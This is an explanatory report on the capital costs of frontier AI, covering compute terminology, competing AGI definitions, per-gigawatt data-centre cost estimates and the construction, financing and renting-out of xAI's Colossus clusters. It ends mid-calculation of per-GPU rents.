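# Capital requirements of frontier AI: what large training clusters cost, and whether AGI needs that money and secret know-how

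## The claim and the terms needed to judge it

Frontier models are the most capable AI models at a given date. A handful of companies build them, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, and the largest computing sites they use cost tens of billions of dollars. Many observers infer that frontier AI depends on large amounts of capital and on technical knowledge that companies keep secret. They often infer the same about artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as skilled people.

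Spending on this scale is recent. In 2012 three researchers at the University of Toronto trained AlexNet, a model that recognises objects in photographs, on two graphics cards in five to six days. By August 2026 Colossus 2, xAI's site in Memphis, Tennessee, had computing power equal to about 1.1 million of Nvidia's H100 chips and had cost about $35.8 billion, according to estimates in *Colossus 2* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the growth of AI. SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026 and has since renamed it SpaceXSI.

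### Training, inference and the machines that do them

A model of this kind is a very long list of numbers, called parameters, plus rules for combining them with an input to produce an output. Training sets the parameters. For a language model, software feeds in text, compares the model's prediction of the next word with the real one, and shifts each parameter slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. Developers repeat this over trillions of words. Inference is the use of the finished model to answer requests, with its parameters fixed. A developer pays for training once per model and for inference with every request.

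The two budgets used to be easier to separate. In 2024 OpenAI introduced its o-series models, which reason better when they use more computation to "think" before answering (OpenAI, 2024). A model's abilities now depend partly on how much its user will spend on each question.

Training and inference both consist mostly of multiplying large tables of numbers. Graphics processing units (GPUs), chips originally designed for video games, do thousands of these multiplications at once. One GPU would take far too long to train a frontier model, so engineers connect many thousands of them into a cluster, where they split the work and constantly exchange partial results.

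"Compute" can mean the hardware or the amount of calculation it does, which engineers count in floating-point operations (FLOP). Because chips differ in speed, Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* measures them in H100-equivalents, each equal to the peak performance of one H100. The group's method note, *Largest AI Data Center*, puts that peak at 1,979 trillion operations per second at 8-bit precision, a coarse number format that speeds up arithmetic. Colossus 2 would therefore peak at about 2.2 × 10²¹ operations per second, or 1.9 × 10²⁶ in a day, though real training jobs reach only part of the peak.

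News reports more often give the size of a cluster in megawatts. Every chip draws electricity and turns it into heat, so the power supply and the cooling plant cap the number of chips a site can run. Power is also what outsiders can estimate when a company does not publish its chip count. Epoch AI usually starts from a site's peak power and works out the compute from the efficiency of the chips that the company is likely to have bought. (IT power covers the computers alone, facility power the whole site including cooling.)

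Megawatts are a poor way to compare the computing capacity of clusters from different years, though. The figures in Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* (2026) imply about 1,230 watts of IT power per H100-equivalent at xAI's older Memphis site. The same calculation gives about 850 watts for Colossus 2, which has newer chips.

Capital expenditure, or capex, is spending on assets that last for years, such as chips, buildings and power plants. Running costs cover electricity, repairs and salaries, as well as rent if the company is a tenant. In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to use all of Colossus 1's computing capacity, while xAI kept the chips. The site's estimated $12.9 billion cost is therefore xAI's capex, not Anthropic's. Renting on this scale still requires a lot of money, or at least landlords who are confident that the tenant can pay. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a reading of the company's stock market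 filing, Mowshowitz (2026) put Anthropic's compute commitments at roughly $800 billion, compared with $141 billion raised.

The cost of a model also differs from the price of the cluster that trains it. Suppose the hardware costs $10 billion and lasts five years, and a developer uses all of it for one three-month training run. The acquisition cost, the up-front price of everything the run uses, is $10 billion. The amortised cost, the share of the hardware's value that the run uses up, is a twentieth of that, or $500 million. Two estimates of the same model's cost can therefore be billions of dollars apart because they use different measures.

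### Four claims in one

Few companies have described their dependence on capital as openly as OpenAI. When it started as a non-profit in 2015, its founders thought progress depended more on the ideas of top researchers than on supercomputing clusters. It raised $137 million in cash donations. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI said it expected to need "substantial resources". A year later it estimated that it would have to raise on the order of $10 billion to build AGI, and it took on investors. In December 2024 it wrote that it once again needed more capital than it had imagined.

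OpenAI published this history to justify a restructuring that investors wanted, so it had a motive to stress its need for capital. The history also gives little support for putting a fixed price on AGI, since Colossus 2 alone has cost more than three times the 2019 estimate.

An account like this runs together four statements that need separate evidence:

1. Building a frontier model today takes billions of dollars.
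2. Staying at the frontier takes ever larger sums.
3. Nobody can build the first AGI without sums of that order.
4. Money fails without proprietary know-how, meaning the methods, data and engineering experience that companies keep to themselves.

Invoices could show what a frontier model costs today, once everyone agreed on which costs to count. Whether that cost will keep rising is a separate question that depends on whether a trend continues. Epoch AI finds that the computing capacity of the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, which is more than a tripling each year. That growth could stop if investors lost patience, but a frontier model would still cost billions.

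The argument is weakest where it moves from the cost of frontier AI to the cost of AGI. "Frontier" means ahead of everyone else, so the cost of staying there depends on what rivals spend. AGI, on most definitions, is a fixed level of ability, and the cost of reaching a given level can fall even while the cost of leading rises every year. A steep rise in spending at the frontier therefore does not, by itself, show what AGI must cost.

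The claim about know-how is also independent of the claim about capital. If a company could get the know-how it needed from published papers and good hiring, anyone with $50 billion could join the leaders, and secrecy would matter little however expensive the clusters were. If the decisive method were cheap to run but known to only a dozen people, secrecy would matter a great deal and capital hardly at all.

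Two of these statements, the one about today's frontier models and the one about the first AGI, are claims that money is necessary. The statement about know-how is a claim that money is not sufficient. A single cheap success would refute a claim that money is necessary, while a rich company's failure would show that money is not sufficient without showing what was missing. Every current frontier developer has billions to spend, but this is weak evidence that billions are necessary, because companies in a race spend what they can raise, whether or not a cheaper route exists.

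"Necessary" can also mean either necessary with today's methods or necessary with any method. Joscha Bach, an AI researcher Musser interviewed in September 2026 for *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, holds that a truly intelligent system should not need vast computing power for even the simplest query. If he is right, AGI does not inherently cost billions. But his remark is an opinion about what is possible, and it gives no reason to expect anyone to find a cheaper method soon.

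The first team to reach a given level of ability has to pay for failed experiments and use the hardware of its day. A follower already knows that the goal is achievable. It can read what the leader published, buy better chips for the same money, and perhaps train its model on the outputs of the leader's model (distillation). A cheap imitation of an expensive model therefore does not disprove the claim that the first AGI will be expensive. Even if that claim is right, later AGIs may cost much less.

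Most people and companies will never need to build a model. They can pay a developer for access to one or download an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can copy. Either way, they can use AI at or near the frontier for a tiny fraction of what it cost to make. It therefore matters whether someone who says AGI will be "available only to the rich" means building it or using it.

### What counts as AGI

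People disagree about whether AGI already exists, which makes the cost of the first one harder to discuss. When OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, told reporters, "Welcome to the AGI era." Asked whether this was a formal declaration, he called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept" (Siegler, *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, 2026). Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, said that AGI had arrived. Neither man specified a definition or a test, according to the AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), and no test is generally accepted.

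Published definitions of AGI set quite different thresholds. OpenAI's charter defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". *Position: Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), a Google DeepMind paper, defines several levels instead. Its "Competent AGI" performs at least as well as the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks. Morris and colleagues think this level best matches many older definitions, and they place OpenAI's threshold two levels higher, at "Exceptional". Evidence that AGI as OpenAI defines it needs $100 billion would not show that Competent AGI does.

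Morris and colleagues also argue that a system that can demonstrably do the tasks is AGI whether or not anyone deploys it. Under that definition, the cost of reaching AGI covers development and enough inference to run the tests. If the definition instead depends on work actually replaced, the cost also includes the data centres needed to serve a whole economy.

A third approach borrows from tests of human intelligence. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) requires AGI to match the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It scores ten abilities, from general knowledge to speed, at ten points each. In these scores, which predate Astra, GPT-4 (2023) got 27 out of 100 and GPT-5 (2025) got 57, with zero for long-term memory storage, the ability to keep learning from new experience. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which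 compares families of definitions, concludes that the systems in the 2025 study do not meet this standard because it requires parity across all ten abilities.

If the ability missing from such a profile requires a new idea, a larger training run may do little to supply it, and money helps mainly by paying for researchers and experiments. But Hendrycks and colleagues also describe how developers compensate for the missing memory by having models process very long inputs from scratch, which takes a lot of compute. Money can therefore substitute to some degree for the missing idea by paying for that compute.

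Two further notions show how a definition can presuppose an answer. OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly once treated AGI as AI that could generate $100 billion in profit, a definition listed in a survey by METR, a group that evaluates AI models. Only a company with enormous sales could meet that standard, so the definition nearly guarantees a need for capital. Hendrycks and colleagues object that a narrow technology such as the iPhone can also earn billions. They also distinguish AGI from "Replacement AI", which does almost all tasks, including physical ones, better and more affordably than people. A system that matched a good engineer but cost ten times her salary could count towards AGI in the competent sense, but it would not qualify as Replacement AI.

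At the other extreme, Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig of Stanford argued in 2023, as Musser recounts, that the language models of the day were already AGI because they could do an open-ended range of things without specific training. If they were right, the cost of the first AGI is already a historical fact. The rough definition given at the outset, the ability to do most intellectual work at the level of skilled people, is closest to Competent AGI. It excludes the models of 2023 and sets no profit threshold.

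### What depends on the answer

If AGI takes tens of billions of dollars and closely held know-how, only a few companies and governments can build it. OpenAI's *Built for broad benefit* opposes letting power concentrate "among a few companies, governments, or individuals". With so few builders, spreading power widely would require rules about access and ownership. If AGI turns out to be cheap, concentration is less of a worry, but control becomes much harder because far more people could build it, including careless and hostile ones.

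Forecasts depend on the same point. A forecaster who thinks compute determines the pace of progress can extrapolate trends in budgets, chip production and power supply. Epoch AI did this before Colossus 2 reached its present size, and projected that the largest training run two years later could use around 2.5 million H100-equivalents. If the decisive step is an idea, forecasters can't use these trends to predict when someone will have it.

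Whether AGI needs a large cluster also affects whether outsiders could monitor the people building it. Epoch AI tracked the growth of Colossus 2 partly by identifying chillers, cooling fans and gas turbines in satellite and drone images, and checked the results against company disclosures. An inspector enforcing a treaty or a law could do the same for any site of that size, but not for two graphics cards in an office. Even at large sites, such images do not show whether the chips are training a new model or running an existing one for customers. They also do not identify the tenant, which at Colossus 1 is a different company from the owner.

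## What a gigawatt of AI computing costs, part by part

Most estimates of a cluster's cost start from how much power it draws. In *Financing the AI Buildout* (2026), the Columbia Business School economist Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that a 200-megawatt training campus costs $8.2 billion, or about $41 billion per gigawatt.

### From megawatts to racks

Engineers call the ratio of facility power to IT power the power usage effectiveness (PUE). Van Nieuwerburgh uses a PUE of 1.2:

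200 MW ÷ 1.2 ≈ 166.7 MW of IT power

Companies buy AI chips by the rack, a cabinet of servers that arrives wired together. Van Nieuwerburgh fills the campus with Nvidia's GB300 NVL72, a rack of 72 GPUs that draws about 142 kilowatts:

166.7 MW ÷ 0.142 MW ≈ 1,170 racks

That makes about 84,000 GPUs. Epoch AI's figures for Colossus 2 imply about 2.5 H100-equivalents per GPU of this type, so the campus would have roughly 210,000 H100-equivalents. That would have made it the largest AI data centre in the world in February 2025, slightly ahead of Colossus 1.

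Epoch AI's *Methodology* uses a default peak-load PUE of 1.2 for hyperscalers such as Google and Amazon and 1.4 for other owners. At 1.4, the same 200 megawatts would run only about 1,000 racks.

Van Nieuwerburgh puts the computing equipment at $5.6 billion, the data centre itself at $2.2 billion and the extra power infrastructure at $0.4 billion. Slides from Columbia Business School divide the equipment further: 70% for GPU servers and their memory, 15% for the network, 7% for storage, 5% for racks and integration, and 3% for ordinary processors. In billions of dollars, that gives:

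| Part | 200 MW campus | Per gigawatt |
|---|---|---|
| GPU servers, including memory | 3.9 | 19.6 |
| Network | 0.8 | 4.2 |
| Data storage | 0.4 | 2.0 |
| Racks and integration | 0.3 | 1.4 |
| Ordinary processors (CPUs) | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Data centre building and plant | 2.2 | 11.0 |
| Substations and grid connection | 0.4 | 2.0 |
| Total | 8.2 | 41.0 |

The last column multiplies the campus figures by five. This is reasonable because most of the large costs grow in proportion to computing capacity, as Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy note in *The Compute Coalition* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment study with its own financial model of data centres. Substation costs rise in steps, but they are a small part of the total.

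The $5.6 billion in the table is a rough estimate. In his March 2026 draft, Van Nieuwerburgh calculated it by assuming that 70% of the 200 megawatts would serve GPUs at $40 million per megawatt, and he thought the campus would hold about 2,000 racks. In September he kept the same total but counted 1,170 racks, about two-fifths fewer. At about $4 million each, those racks come to $4.7 billion, which leaves $0.9 billion for other equipment.

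### What the money buys

GPU servers account for nearly half of the budget. Part of that pays for high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which sits beside each GPU because the chip would otherwise be idle much of the time for lack of data. Memory prices fluctuate widely and cause much of the disagreement about what a rack costs.

The brokerage Bernstein estimated in June 2026 that Nvidia's newer rack, the Vera Rubin NVL72, was priced at $9.1 million, according to 卜, in *英伟达数据中心成本大涨，这笔账对科技巨头还划算吗?*. The 72 GPUs account for $3.96 million of this, at about $55,000 each. Memory and storage add about $3.2 million and networking about $1.3 million. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) sold for about $16.60 per gigabyte at the time, but Bernstein used the price it expected in 2027, about $53. This adds about $750,000 to each rack, or about $2.7 billion per gigawatt. By October, Bernstein had revised its assumptions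 about memory prices and storage capacity and cut its estimate to $7.52 million per rack, according to 金融界's *伯恩斯坦：1GW数据中心资本开支约346亿至395亿美元* (2026).

Inside each rack, the network joins 72 GPUs with links fast enough that software can treat them almost as one very large chip. Switches and optical fibre connect the racks to each other. A slow network leaves expensive chips idle, so it makes sense to spend 15% of the equipment budget on it. CPUs feed data to the GPUs and schedule their work. Storage holds the training data and regular backups of the partly trained model, so that a hardware failure does not wipe out weeks of progress.

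The building is mostly a shell around electrical and cooling equipment. A rack of ordinary servers often drew 5 to 10 kilowatts, and fans could cool it. For a 142-kilowatt rack, operators need to pipe liquid directly to the chips and carry the heat to chillers, cooling towers or large fans outdoors. Diesel generators provide backup power.

Van Nieuwerburgh's $0.4 billion covers the substations that step down high-voltage power, upgrades to transmission lines and the connection to the grid. It does not cover a power station, and Epoch AI's cost model also assumes that the grid supplies all the electricity. Yet many developers install gas turbines or engines on site, because waiting for the grid is expensive. Phillips-Robins and colleagues averaged Epoch AI's records of large US projects and found that sites with their own generation took 13 months from start to first operation, compared with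 25 months for sites that relied on the grid. In their model of a 100-megawatt site, a one-year delay reduces the site's value by about $540 million, more than the $441 million lost if electricity prices double. Owners in a hurry will therefore pay extra for turbines, and their sites will cost more per gigawatt than either estimate allows.

### Other estimates

Epoch AI puts the capital cost at $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, made up of $26 billion for servers and networks and $12 billion for construction, land and utility works. Van Nieuwerburgh's estimate is $41 billion per gigawatt of power for the whole site. His campus costs about $49 billion per gigawatt of IT power, while Epoch AI's figure is typically about $30 billion per gigawatt of facility power. His estimate is roughly a third higher on either basis.

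About two-thirds of the gap is in computing equipment, which he puts at $33.6 billion per gigawatt of IT power. This is partly because he allots all 166.7 megawatts to GPU racks. Epoch AI assumes that a site's total IT power is 1.14 times what its AI servers draw, because other computers and network equipment also need power. On that assumption, the campus could power only about 1,030 racks. At $4 million per rack, the smaller number would cut the total by nearly $0.6 billion, or $3.4 billion per gigawatt of IT power. Price differences probably explain much of the rest. He uses the cost of GB300 racks, while Epoch AI's cost model uses the older GB200, and its database applies one cost per watt to every site regardless of its chips.

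Most of an apparent price drop also comes from a change in units. In November 2025, Epoch AI put the cost at $44 billion per gigawatt of "server power". Dividing that by 1.14 gives $38.6 billion, almost exactly the current figure for IT power.

Epoch AI's estimate of $35.8 billion for Colossus 2 is very nearly the site's 946 megawatts multiplied by the flat rate of $38 billion per gigawatt, so it is not a total of what xAI actually paid. Van Nieuwerburgh's ratio would put the same site at about $47 billion.

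Bernstein's estimates have changed a lot within a year. In late 2025 the firm put a gigawatt of Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which includes the GB200 and GB300, at about $35 billion, as reported in *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* (2025). By June 2026 it had raised this to $40.5 billion and put Vera Rubin at $47.3 billion. That October it gave a range of $34.6 billion to $39.5 billion across several chip designs, with Vera Rubin at the top. A lower rack price explains about $5.6 billion of the $7.8 billion fall for Vera Rubin, so Bernstein must also have lowered other assumptions.

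Foxconn's figure should not count as a second estimate supporting the higher cost, because it is almost certainly the same calculation as Bernstein's. Wccftech's *Foxconn Pegs NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Datacenter at $47 Billion Per Gigawatt* quotes Young Liu, chairman of the server assembler, whose numbers include 3,557 racks at $9.1 million each, exactly as in Bernstein's June report.

Nvidia's own figures are relatively high. In NVIDIA's *Q3 2026 Earnings Call* (2025), Jensen Huang said the company's products accounted for $20 billion to $25 billion of the cost of a gigawatt in the Hopper generation, which includes the H100, and about $30 billion in the Blackwell generation. He expected more for Rubin. His Blackwell figure exceeds Van Nieuwerburgh's total of $28 billion for all equipment per gigawatt of facility power, though the two would be consistent if Huang meant IT power. He was also speaking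 to investors, who welcome rising sales per gigawatt. A steady rise is far from established, because Epoch AI finds that the cost of AI chips per watt has been almost flat over time, and Bernstein's October figure for Vera Rubin is slightly below its June figure for Blackwell.

A reasonable range for a new site is $30 billion to $45 billion per gigawatt of facility power. The cost stays in that range even if a company designs its own chips. The cheapest design in Bernstein's October comparison, OpenAI's own Jalapeno chip, saves about 12% compared with Nvidia's Vera Rubin.

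### The cost per year

Chips and buildings lose their value at very different speeds, so an average over the whole $41 billion would mislead. The usual method turns each purchase into a constant yearly charge that pays back the price and also earns a return on the money tied up:

yearly charge = price × r ÷ (1 − (1 + r)⁻ⁿ)

Here *n* is the asset's life in years and *r* is the yearly return investors require. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate *r* at about 6% after inflation for large technology companies. At that rate, the yearly charge for an asset that lasts five years is about 0.24 of its price, the same factor Epoch AI uses for servers and networks. For buildings, Epoch AI uses 0.13, which corresponds to a life of about eleven years at 6%.

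By Van Nieuwerburgh's figures, a gigawatt site has $28 billion of equipment, which lasts five years and costs about $6.6 billion a year. The building and power works account for the other $13 billion and cost $1.7 billion a year.

Electricity comes next. The site has 833 megawatts of IT power but does not use all of it all the time. Epoch AI assumes 71% utilisation, an average PUE of 1.14 and a price of 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour. (The average is lower than the 1.2 used to size the site, since cooling works hardest on the hottest days.) Over a year of 8,760 hours:

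833 MW × 0.71 × 1.14 × 8,760 h ≈ 5.9 million MWh

That costs about $0.5 billion. Maintenance, staff, taxes, land and water add about $0.3 billion if they scale with Epoch AI's total of $0.9 billion a year for running a gigawatt of IT power. The table shows the yearly cost in billions of dollars for three chip lifetimes, assuming the rest of the computing equipment lasts as long as the chips.

| | 3 years | 5 years | 6 years |
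|---|---|---|---|
| Computing equipment | 10.5 | 6.6 | 5.7 |
| Building and power works | 1.7 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| Electricity | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Other running costs | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Total, rounded | 13 | 9 | 8 |

Shortening the equipment's assumed life from six years to three adds nearly $5 billion a year, almost ten times the electricity bill. Epoch AI's estimate for its own model site varies by a similar amount, from $7 billion a year if the equipment lasts seven years to about $13 billion if it lasts three, with a base case of $8.5 billion. With a five-year life, the total in the middle column is roughly $2.50 per GPU per hour, whether or not the GPU is in use.

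Bernstein's June report gives a much larger electricity bill, $1.3 billion a year, because it assumes 15 cents per kilowatt-hour and a site that runs at full power all year. Its annual depreciation of $7.9 billion is still six times as large. That figure spreads the full $47.3 billion over six years, which treats the building as if it wore out as fast as the chips, and it leaves out the return that investors expect.

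Nobody yet knows how long current chips will stay useful, which depends on more than physical wear. On Bernstein's figures, a Vera Rubin rack does 3.5 times as much 8-bit arithmetic as a Blackwell rack. It draws 220 kilowatts, compared with Van Nieuwerburgh's figure of 142 for a GB300, which is a Blackwell rack. An owner who cannot get more power could therefore more than double a site's computing capacity by replacing chips that still work. Nvidia has also said it will release new chips every year instead of every two years, which could lower the rent that older chips earn. Phillips-Robins and colleagues assume replacement every four years, which would bring the yearly cost to about $10.5 billion, but they call this assumption controversial. If chips remain scarce, owners may run old ones for much longer.

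Chips have short lives, so a company keeps needing capital even if it never builds another site. If it replaces its equipment every five years, each replacement costs about $28 billion per gigawatt at today's prices.

### How the record has grown

The cost of the computing hardware in leading supercomputers has multiplied by about 1.9 each year since 2019, according to Epoch AI. In June 2022 the most expensive machine was Frontier, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, which reportedly cost $200 million. Three years later it was xAI's Colossus, with more than $7 billion of hardware.

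Those two machines illustrate the trend poorly, because the cost rose about 3.3 times a year between them. At 1.9 times a year, $200 million would have grown to only $1.4 billion. The slower rate describes leading supercomputers as a group over a longer period, while the cost of the most expensive machine grew much faster. The $7 billion also excludes the building. Epoch AI's later figure of $12.9 billion for the same site covers everything, including chips that xAI added afterwards.

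Epoch AI estimated that by late November 2026 Colossus 2 was the largest AI data center by both power and computing capacity, with 1,246 megawatts of IT power and about 1.5 million H100-equivalents. Amazon's New Carlisle site in Indiana, which Anthropic uses, was second in power with 1,037 megawatts. OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, was second in computing capacity with about 1.0 million H100-equivalents.

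At Epoch AI's flat rate, Colossus 2 now holds about $32 billion of computing hardware and has cost about $47 billion in all. The hardware figure is more than four times the June 2025 record. Growth of 1.9 times a year from that record would have given about $17 billion by now. The comparison is rough because Epoch AI estimated the two sites by different methods, but the difference in methods would not easily explain so wide a gap. Epoch AI expects the site to reach 1,531 megawatts in early 2027, at a total cost of $58 billion.

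## Colossus: how it was built, paid for and rented out

Elon Musk founded xAI in 2023 to build Grok, a family of language models. His rocket company, SpaceX, now reports xAI and the social network X together as its AI segment. That segment's capital spending grew from less than $0.5 billion in 2023 to more than $16.4 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. SpaceX attributes the growth mainly to data centres. Its two largest are in the Memphis area.

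### From one factory to two states

In 2024 xAI took over a former appliance factory in Memphis and filled it with about 100,000 H100s. The first cluster came online in 122 days and had about 130 megawatts of "compute power", according to SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which companies must file before selling shares to the public. xAI has said it doubled the cluster in about 92 more days. Epoch AI puts the site at 100,000 H100-equivalents in early September 2024 and 200,000 in mid-February 2025, five and a half months later. Both accounts could be right if xAI started counting the 92 days after it finished the first phase.

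Colossus 2 raises the same problem. SpaceX says the site's first cluster, with about 110,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips, took 91 days. Epoch AI saw land being cleared in a satellite image from the end of February 2025 and dates the working cluster to 19 October, nearly eight months later. The cluster may have started somewhat earlier, because satellites photograph the site only occasionally. SpaceX compares its 91 days with an industry benchmark of about two years for a 100-megawatt data centre on empty land. That comparison is too favourable to xAI, because both Memphis sites already had a building when it began work. Eight months is still shorter than the 13-month average that Phillips-Robins and colleagues found for sites with their own power generation.

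The site has roughly doubled twice since then. The table gives Epoch AI's estimates. The GPU counts up to June come from SpaceX, and the November count assumes the newest chips are as fast as the earlier ones.

| Colossus 2 | GPUs | IT power (MW) | H100-equivalents | Estimated cost ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 110,000 | 239 | 278,000 | 9.1 |
| April 2026 | 220,000 | 490 | 556,000 | 18.6 |
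| June 2026 | 440,000 | 946 | 1,112,000 | 35.8 |
| Late November 2026 | about 580,000 | 1,246 | 1,475,000 | about 47 |

SpaceX's *Confidential Draft Submission No. 1 Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), submitted to the regulator in March 2026, called xAI the first company to deploy a "gigawatt-scale AI training cluster", but put the two Memphis sites at 0.7 gigawatts combined. Epoch AI estimates that Colossus 2 did not pass a gigawatt on its own until the second half of the year.

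### Gas turbines first, the grid later

xAI did not wait for the grid. It brought both sites online "almost entirely through on-site power generation", as SpaceX puts it, backed by large batteries. The turbines for Colossus 2 stand just across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi, and Epoch AI suggests that xAI put them there to get faster approval.

The grid connection came about thirteen months after the first cluster. On 29 November 2026 Musk announced a 500-kilovolt link to the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), the region's federally owned utility. He said it would supply "almost a gigawatt of additional power" (Faisal, 2026, *SpaceX's Colossus 2 Is Plugging Into the TVA Grid*). Two days later, Focal News' *Musk's Colossus 2 AI Data Center Now Drawing Power From TVA Grid* (2026) reported that the link was in use. Based on Phillips-Robins and colleagues' estimate of what a year's delay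 costs, waiting for TVA would have cost xAI well over a billion dollars, even if it had never expanded beyond the first cluster.

Building fast also affected the neighbours, because the gas turbines xAI used emit nitrogen oxides, which contribute to smog. In 2025 the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, and the Southern Environmental Law Center accused xAI of running dozens of turbines at Colossus 1 without air permits, near neighbourhoods that already had poor air. xAI said it was complying with the law and relied on an exemption for temporary turbines. Mississippi regulators later permitted 41 turbines at Southaven, as Faisal notes. Estimates of cost per gigawatt don't include the pollution or the legal risk.

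SpaceX told investors in June that a dedicated gas plant would become the main power source for Colossus 2, with the grid as a supplement. If Musk's figure of "almost a gigawatt" is accurate, the grid could supply a large part of the power the site uses today.

### Why the published sizes disagree

Published figures for the size of Colossus differ by hundreds of megawatts, mostly because sources count different things.

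| Figure | Date | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| 946 MW | June 2026 | IT power at Colossus 2 |
| 1.29 GW | September 2026 | IT power at Colossus 1 and 2 together |
| 1.4 GW | End of June 2026 | Installed GPUs in all of SpaceX's data centres |
| 1,246 MW | Late November 2026 | IT power at Colossus 2 |

The second figure appears in *Musk and Colossus* (Heffernan, 2026), a trading news site article that uses Epoch AI's data and treats the Memphis sites as one campus. The article also gives totals of 670,000 accelerators and $48.7 billion of capital. Subtracting Epoch AI's June figures for Colossus 2 leaves about 344 megawatts, 230,000 chips and $12.9 billion. The $12.9 billion is exactly Epoch AI's estimate for Colossus 1, so the two sources agree when they cover the same sites.

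SpaceX's figure, which SiliconANGLE took from the company's second-quarter results, is harder to reconcile. SpaceX multiplies the number of GPUs installed in its data centres by the power each one draws, leaving out cooling and other overhead. The result should be slightly lower than Epoch AI's figure for IT power, but it is higher. SpaceX may be counting chips that were installed but not yet running, or chips at smaller sites elsewhere. Its figure was also higher in the spring, when it reported 1.0 gigawatt and Epoch AI's estimates for the two Memphis sites totalled about 0.83.

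Cooling further widens the spread in power figures. Epoch AI notes that a facility's total power capacity is typically 20% to 50% above its IT power, so a news report could fairly put Colossus 2's capacity in late November at anywhere from 1.5 to 1.9 gigawatts.

Rankings also go out of date within weeks. In early November, Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) still ranked Colossus 2 second because it used the June figure.

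### Expansion plans

Musk has announced two more Colossus 2 sites in Southaven, named Gun Range and Spam, and aims to have them running by the end of 2026, according to ServerNews' *Spam и Gun Range* (2026). SpaceX's target for 2027 is much larger, at about 13 gigawatts, up from 10 gigawatts two months earlier, according to Knuhtsen, Eliahou Ontiveros and Patel (2026) in *Elon Is Doing It Again*. They write for SemiAnalysis, a research firm that sells data on the industry, and they think the target is achievable. They counted 3.6 gigawatts under construction across several locations and had identified more than 9 gigawatts of possible capacity.

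Building 13 gigawatts may be physically achievable, but paying for it looks harder. At $30 billion to $45 billion per gigawatt, it would cost roughly $400 billion to $600 billion. SpaceX's AI spending in the third quarter of 2026 ran at about $66 billion a year, so it would have to rise at least sixfold, or other companies would have to pay for most of the chips. The 3.6 gigawatts already under construction are a better guide to what SpaceX will soon have, and even those would cost more than $100 billion at the same prices.

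### Where the money came from

SpaceX's filings and results show how quickly the AI segment's capital expenditure has grown:

| Period | AI capex ($ billion) |
|---|---|
| 2023 | 0.5 |
| 2024 | 5.6 |
| 2025 | 12.7 |
| First quarter of 2026 | 7.7 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 15.8 |
| Third quarter of 2026 | more than 16.4 |

The second-quarter figure comes from Engadget's *SpaceX's first public earnings statement shows the financials of an AI company*. In nine months SpaceX spent about $40 billion on AI, more than three times the total for 2025.

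The AI segment could not have paid for this itself. In 2025 it had revenue of $3.2 billion, much of it from advertising and subscriptions on X, and an operating loss of $6.4 billion. SpaceX's satellite internet business, Starlink, was profitable, but the whole group's operations generated only $6.8 billion in cash that year. That was about half of what the AI segment spent on capital assets, and lenders and investors supplied the rest.

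Before the merger with SpaceX, xAI issued secured notes at 12.5% interest, a rate that Fortune (2026) compares to what a distressed borrower would pay. To raise more cash, an xAI subsidiary also sold GPUs to entities run by Valor, an investment firm, and leased them back for its own data centres. According to SpaceWar, the lease payments total about $20.2 billion, and Valor's founder, Antonio Gracias, sits on SpaceX's board.

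SpaceX's auditor, PwC, classed the arrangement as a "failed sale leaseback". Under US accounting rules, a sale counts only if the buyer takes control of the asset. Otherwise, the seller keeps the asset on its books and treats the cash as a loan, so xAI had in effect borrowed against its GPUs. The Valor entities collected about $885 million in 2025 and $857 million in the first two months of 2026, when payments averaged more than $400 million a month.

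The merger gave xAI access to much cheaper credit. In March 2026 SpaceX took out a $20 billion bridge loan, a short-term loan to cover it until longer-term funding arrives, and used it to pay off the 12.5% notes along with other debts of xAI and X. The new loan is unsecured, and its interest rate is far lower, at a standard benchmark plus 0.75 to 1.75 percentage points. The chips and xAI's models had not changed, but the lenders now had a claim on a group that owned Starlink. The loan agreement forbids SpaceX to sell Starlink's assets outside the group, which suggests the lenders were counting on Starlink's earnings.

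SpaceX sold shares to the public in June 2026. Its draft filing had listed the expansion of its AI computing infrastructure first among the uses for the money. But the terms of the bridge loan also required it to put the net proceeds towards repayment within six months. Part of the new shareholders' money was therefore due to replace debt that xAI and X had taken on as private companies. At the end of March, the group owed $29.1 billion in all and held $23.7 billion in cash and short-term securities.

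xAI's experience supports the claim that a frontier-scale cluster takes billions of dollars, but it also shows that a developer does not need to earn those billions first. xAI had a founder who controlled a profitable satellite business and could merge the two companies. Few other start-ups could copy that.

### The tenants

xAI built Colossus to train Grok, yet it now rents much of the capacity to competitors, a sign that owning a giant cluster does not by itself produce the leading model. Anthropic signed in May 2026 and Google in June, according to The Next Web's *Elon Musk said SpaceX will hit $1trn in revenue by 2030*.

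Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month for about 325,000 GPUs under a contract that runs through May 2029. Google agreed to pay $920 million a month for about 110,000. Reflection, a start-up that develops open-weight models, pays $150 million a month. The three contracts total $2.3 billion a month, or nearly $28 billion a year.

A month has about 730 hours, so the implied rents per GPU are:

Anthropic: $1.25 billion ÷ (325,000 × 730) ≈ $5.30 an hour

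Google: $920 million ÷ (110,000 × 730) ≈ $11.50 an hour

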